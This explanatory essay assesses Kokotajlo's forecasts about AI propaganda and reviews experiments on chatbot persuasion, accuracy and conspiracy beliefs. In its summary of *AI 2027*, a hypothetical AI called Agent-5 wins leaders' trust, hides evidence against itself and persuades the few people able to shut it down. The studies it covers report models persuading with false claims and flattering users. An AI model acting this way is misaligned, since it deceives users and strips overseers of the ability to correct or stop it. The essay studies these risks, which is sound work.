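On censorship, he concluded after ChatGPT's release that he had been mostly wrong about the pace. He had read that the US National Science Foundation, which funds research on detecting disinformation, was only starting to explore how it might use ChatGPT. He inferred that it had probably not adopted weaker language models either. This is weak evidence about censorship in general, since the foundation does not run a social network, and he said he did not know what the social media companies were using.

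The technology may have met his forecast of a hundredfold fall in cost, even if its use has not. If a moderator earns $20 an hour and checks 200 posts in that time, each check costs 10 cents. A hundredfold fall would bring that to a tenth of a cent, and a language model can read a short post for less. But a censor also has to write rules, correct mistakes and handle appeals, and the total cost is rarely public.

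The reviewer's other predictions have similar problems. A government could spend $1 billion on automated propaganda without anyone finding out, so the lack of a revelation would be weak evidence that none had done so. The reviewer's example of conflicts spilling over from the internet was the protests that followed the 2020 American election. Those came two years before ChatGPT, so a further rise in such conflicts would not show that AI was responsible. Kokotajlo's forecast of patchwork regulation was hard to get wrong, because countries rarely pass identical laws.

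### Kokotajlo's own verdict

Kokotajlo became less worried before he decided that he had been wrong. In a comment on the story after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that he was "a bit less concerned" about AI propaganda, was "not sure why", and might just be in a more optimistic mood. ChatGPT's popularity reassured him that he was right to put chatbots at the centre of the story, but he did not give it as the reason he was less concerned. He thought it was too early to tell whether events were diverging from his propaganda forecast.

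In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised the accuracy of Kokotajlo's story but listed the predicted rise in AI propaganda among its misses. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had already been sceptical about chatbot propaganda in 2023 and was one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*.

In the 2026 interview Kokotajlo agreed, telling Collier, "I basically missed this." He thought AI propaganda had happened, but on a smaller scale than he had feared. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and political parties had been slower than he expected to use the technology for bad purposes. But he now thought this might be untrue, and said he was confused and wanted to think about it more.

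He then offered another explanation. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to him openly left-wing and willing to use moderation to influence debate. He assumed that they would continue, that AI would make them more effective, and that their opponents would build separate services in response. Instead, such moderation became "uncool". Some of the companies sided with Donald Trump, and others became more neutral. If this explanation is right, he was wrong mainly about politics, because he treated the behaviour of a few companies in one period as a lasting trend. The explanation also supports Karnofsky's objection that persuasion needs someone with a motive to pay for it.

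Kokotajlo still had "huge error bars" on the size of the effect. He thought it possible that AI propaganda was exactly as influential as he had predicted and nobody had noticed, or that its influence was negligible. The first possibility is hard to accept for the story as a whole, because even if people might have missed secret campaigns, they would have noticed an internet divided into four territories and a population that mostly kept to one of them. The absence of these results is evidence against a large effect, but a smaller one is still possible, such as a slight shift in what people believe or in which opinions they think are popular.

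A reader of the interview replied that Kokotajlo had been right after all, though in a less visible way. The reader argued that AI already shapes debate through chatbots that flatter people into thinking less critically, software that blocks posts before publication, and recommendation systems that select what people see. The reader added that social media platforms now let AI agents run accounts without telling the audience, and suggested that direct political influence might matter less than the combined effect of systems built to hold attention and predict behaviour.

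This is close to the 2020 essay's concern, since a chatbot that always agrees with its user could damage collective reasoning without promoting any ideology. But it is a poor defence of the 2021 story, in which people use AI to push chosen opinions and the public gathers in a few camps. Flattery would more likely leave each person with the views they already had. Recommendation systems were already widespread in 2020, so their existence can't confirm a forecast about what would come next. The reader gave no evidence that any of these things had made public reasoning worse.

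### What *AI 2027* kept

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its account of 2025 and 2026 covers coding, chips, espionage and jobs, but not propaganda dividing the public. Persuasion appears later, in a different role.

In August 2027, American officials worry that AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies do. In October, a leaked memo reveals that the leading company's newest AI may be working against it. Chinese and Russian bots, which have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, add to the public anger. The bots have only a minor influence, since the public was already suspicious and the memo gives it good reason to be.

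The most important persuasion comes in the ending where the company keeps racing. An AI called Agent-5, far more capable than any human researcher, gains the trust of the company's leaders and then of senior politicians. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and keeps evidence against it from the people who could stop it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoided claiming that it could talk anyone into anything.

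The public mood is almost the opposite of the one in the 2021 story. By December 2027, politics is friendlier and less partisan. People remember that earlier warnings of "massive disinformation", much like Kokotajlo's own forecast, never came true, so they dismiss the new warnings about Agent-5.

*AI 2027* also changes how persuasion leads to a loss of control. In 2020 Kokotajlo feared that humans using persuasion tools could bring about the point of no return before AGI. In the later scenario, AI already surpasses people by December 2027, which is probably the last month in which they could have kept control of their future. The persuader is an AI with its own goals, and it needs to persuade only the few people who could shut it down.

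## How persuasive AI has become, and whether public reasoning has worsened

Much of the 2020 essay rested on guesses about persuasion that researchers have since tested. In most of their experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A comparison group has no such conversation. The chatbot's effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

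### Size, training and facts

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The typical effect was 9.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, as Kokotajlo would have expected, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a finished model, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

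Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to the feedback loop in Kokotajlo's essay. They recorded how people's opinions changed in 56,283 conversations and trained a second model to predict these changes. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased opinion change by 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but by only about 0.6 points for the leading companies' own models. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

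So developers can use feedback to train AI to persuade, at low cost. At $20 an hour, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about $170,000 in participants' time, or about 0.2% of the $100 million that Barnes imagined. But these participants reported their opinions in a survey. A company that used its ordinary users for this training would have to infer their opinions from their chats, a difficulty that Kokotajlo and Collier discussed in 2026.

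The feedback method also weakens one of Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting fewer ideologies, his assumption that large groups would have much better tools. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A poor group could therefore have had a tool about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before, though rich groups can still pay to reach more people.

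The best strategy was to supply a lot of information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told models only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Kokotajlo had imagined something quite different, a slow psychological script. Nobody in these experiments tried a script that ran for weeks, so an effective one may still exist, but chatbots became persuasive without it.

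The models' claims were often inaccurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because when they told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. But a developer who rewards a model only for changing minds may unintentionally make it less truthful.

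### Tailoring to the individual

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to be much more effective when they had information about their target. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the gain from personal information averaged 0.43 points and did not exceed one point with any method. The methods included giving the model a person's starting opinion and reasons, and training it on data that included age, gender and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

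These results are evidence against the idea that a demographic profile makes AI much more persuasive. They are weaker evidence about what a company could do with years of someone's private conversations. Even without a profile, a chatbot adapts to what a person says, and this may be the kind of tailoring that matters. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, so the benefit's size probably depends on the model and the task.

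### Chatbots against skilled people

Whether persuasion had "room for growth" depends partly on how close human persuaders already were to the limit. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not beat the human persuaders overall.

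Earlier studies were just as mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled their results and found no consistent difference between models and people. Newer models are more persuasive than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

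The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When restricted to the debaters' speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Kokotajlo was therefore right that there was room to improve on human persuaders, although much of the improvement so far comes from writing faster.

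When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

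Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but the fact-heavy style that works best on opinions works less well on actions.

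### Elections and news feeds

Opinions about candidates are harder to move. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than people who already agreed. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points". Experiments in Canada and Poland had similar results. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, voters can end the conversation whenever they want.

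Per minute of use, chatbots now seem more persuasive than Kokotajlo expected in 2021. But people spend far more time with the recommendation algorithms he called feeders, and one experiment shows that they matter too. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X, who spent an average of 44 minutes a day on their feeds. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week it moved such posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

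Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Most had not noticed any change in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after the experiment, so their results don't show how long the effect lasted. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found that showing posts in chronological order did not affect polarisation, which suggests that what a feed contains matters more than whether an algorithm sorts it.

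This supports Kokotajlo's claim that language models let developers measure subtle things and optimise for them. A platform could use the same tool to calm its users as easily as to anger them. Neither change had a measurable effect on how much people used X.

### Whether the true side wins

Kokotajlo doubted that the truth would "rise to the top" if every side had powerful persuasion tools. The best test of this so far is by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both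 directions, so the safeguards made little difference.

On average, arguments against a conspiracy theory changed private beliefs no more than arguments for it, which supports Kokotajlo's forecast. But arguments against the theory more often produced very large changes of mind. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. And when participants drafted social media posts, arguments against the theory had a large effect on what they were willing to share, while arguments for it had little. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

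Kokotajlo had acknowledged that people might help the truth win by setting the rules of debate, and one simple rule worked well. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to refute them hardly changed. It could still mislead by selecting true facts. Of four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and when they did, 41% to 89% of their claims were false. Whether AI persuasion helps the truth therefore depends heavily on AI developers' choices.

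AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories before much is known about an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who suspected a conspiracy within days of the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases. After the attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

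The lasting benefits differed between the two experiments. After a second man was charged with trying to kill Trump, two months after the first experiment, participants who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on suspicions about a later attack on a church, but they slightly reduced belief in conspiracies in general.

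Chatbots that nobody has told to persuade may also influence people through flattery. In the first experiment with GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more, when it supported a theory they half believed. But these experiments don't measure the effect of flattery itself, because the researchers told the chatbot which side to argue.

### Whether people learn to resist

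Kokotajlo expected people to learn to resist persuasion tools, but not quickly enough. There are some signs of learning. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude began with a 13-point advantage over human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. The decline came mostly when it argued for wrong answers. After people had recognized one of its arguments as false, they accepted its later advice less often. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, although people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

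People are also harder to persuade when they suspect an AI of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so this suspicion also makes people resist good arguments. Labelling a message as AI-generated, however, has not made it less persuasive.

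People are also poor at spotting a persuader's false claims. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to. In a quiz, people soon notice that a partner is unreliable because they know some of the answers, but they can rarely check political arguments this way.

### From a conversation to a society

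A large persuasive effect in an experiment can produce only a tiny change in national opinion. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by 10 points among the 1% of people who talk to it. The national average then moves by 0.1 points. If the effect fades to a seventh of its original size, roughly as in the 2026 experiments, about 0.014 points remain. If an equally persuasive opposing chatbot reaches as many people, the average doesn't move at all.

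The number of people a chatbot reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A chatbot that shifts its users by only half a point but reaches half the population moves the population average by 0.25 points, two and a half times the initial effect of the far more persuasive chatbot in the first example. This is why a slight bias in a popular assistant would worry Kokotajlo more than an obvious propaganda bot. His prediction that small improvements would matter remains plausible but unproven, because it depends on how many people the tools reach and how often.

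Researchers also pay participants to give the conversation their attention. The conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long hearing a stranger argue about policy. But people return to their own chatbots for months and may trust them more than a stranger. A single conversation in an experiment could therefore overstate the influence of political bots and understate that of a familiar assistant.

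### Has public reasoning become worse?

The evidence for Kokotajlo's central claim, which was about whole societies, is much weaker than the evidence that AI can persuade. One common measure of polarization is how warmly people feel towards the opposing party. Piccardi and colleagues compared their 2.1-degree effect to three years of change in American society, which implies that feelings have been cooling by about 0.7 degrees a year. But this trend began long before ChatGPT. To blame AI, one would have to show that the cooling sped up for a reason other than elections, the pandemic or changes at the social media companies.

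Shared factual belief is another possible measure. Within a week of the 2024 attempt on Trump's life, half of Americans had heard that it was staged and 38% had heard that Democratic operatives planned it, according to a survey cited by Costello and colleagues. Only 11% and 12%, respectively, believed these stories. The figures show how fast a rumour can spread and that most people who hear one don't accept it. They can't show whether shared belief has declined without comparable surveys taken after similar events in earlier years.

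Trust in news is even harder to interpret. People reason worse if they lose trust in accurate reporting, but they may reason better if they lose trust in a careless outlet. Trust could also fall without AI, because of politicians' attacks on the press or the press's own errors.

None of these measures can isolate AI's effect, because there is no comparable society without AI. AI also both harms and helps public reasoning, so a steady average could hide harm from propaganda that is offset by chatbots correcting mistakes. A long experiment like the one on X, with AI-written posts removed from some people's feeds, could measure part of the effect on individuals. It would still show little about how well governments and other institutions reason, which was a large part of Kokotajlo's concern.
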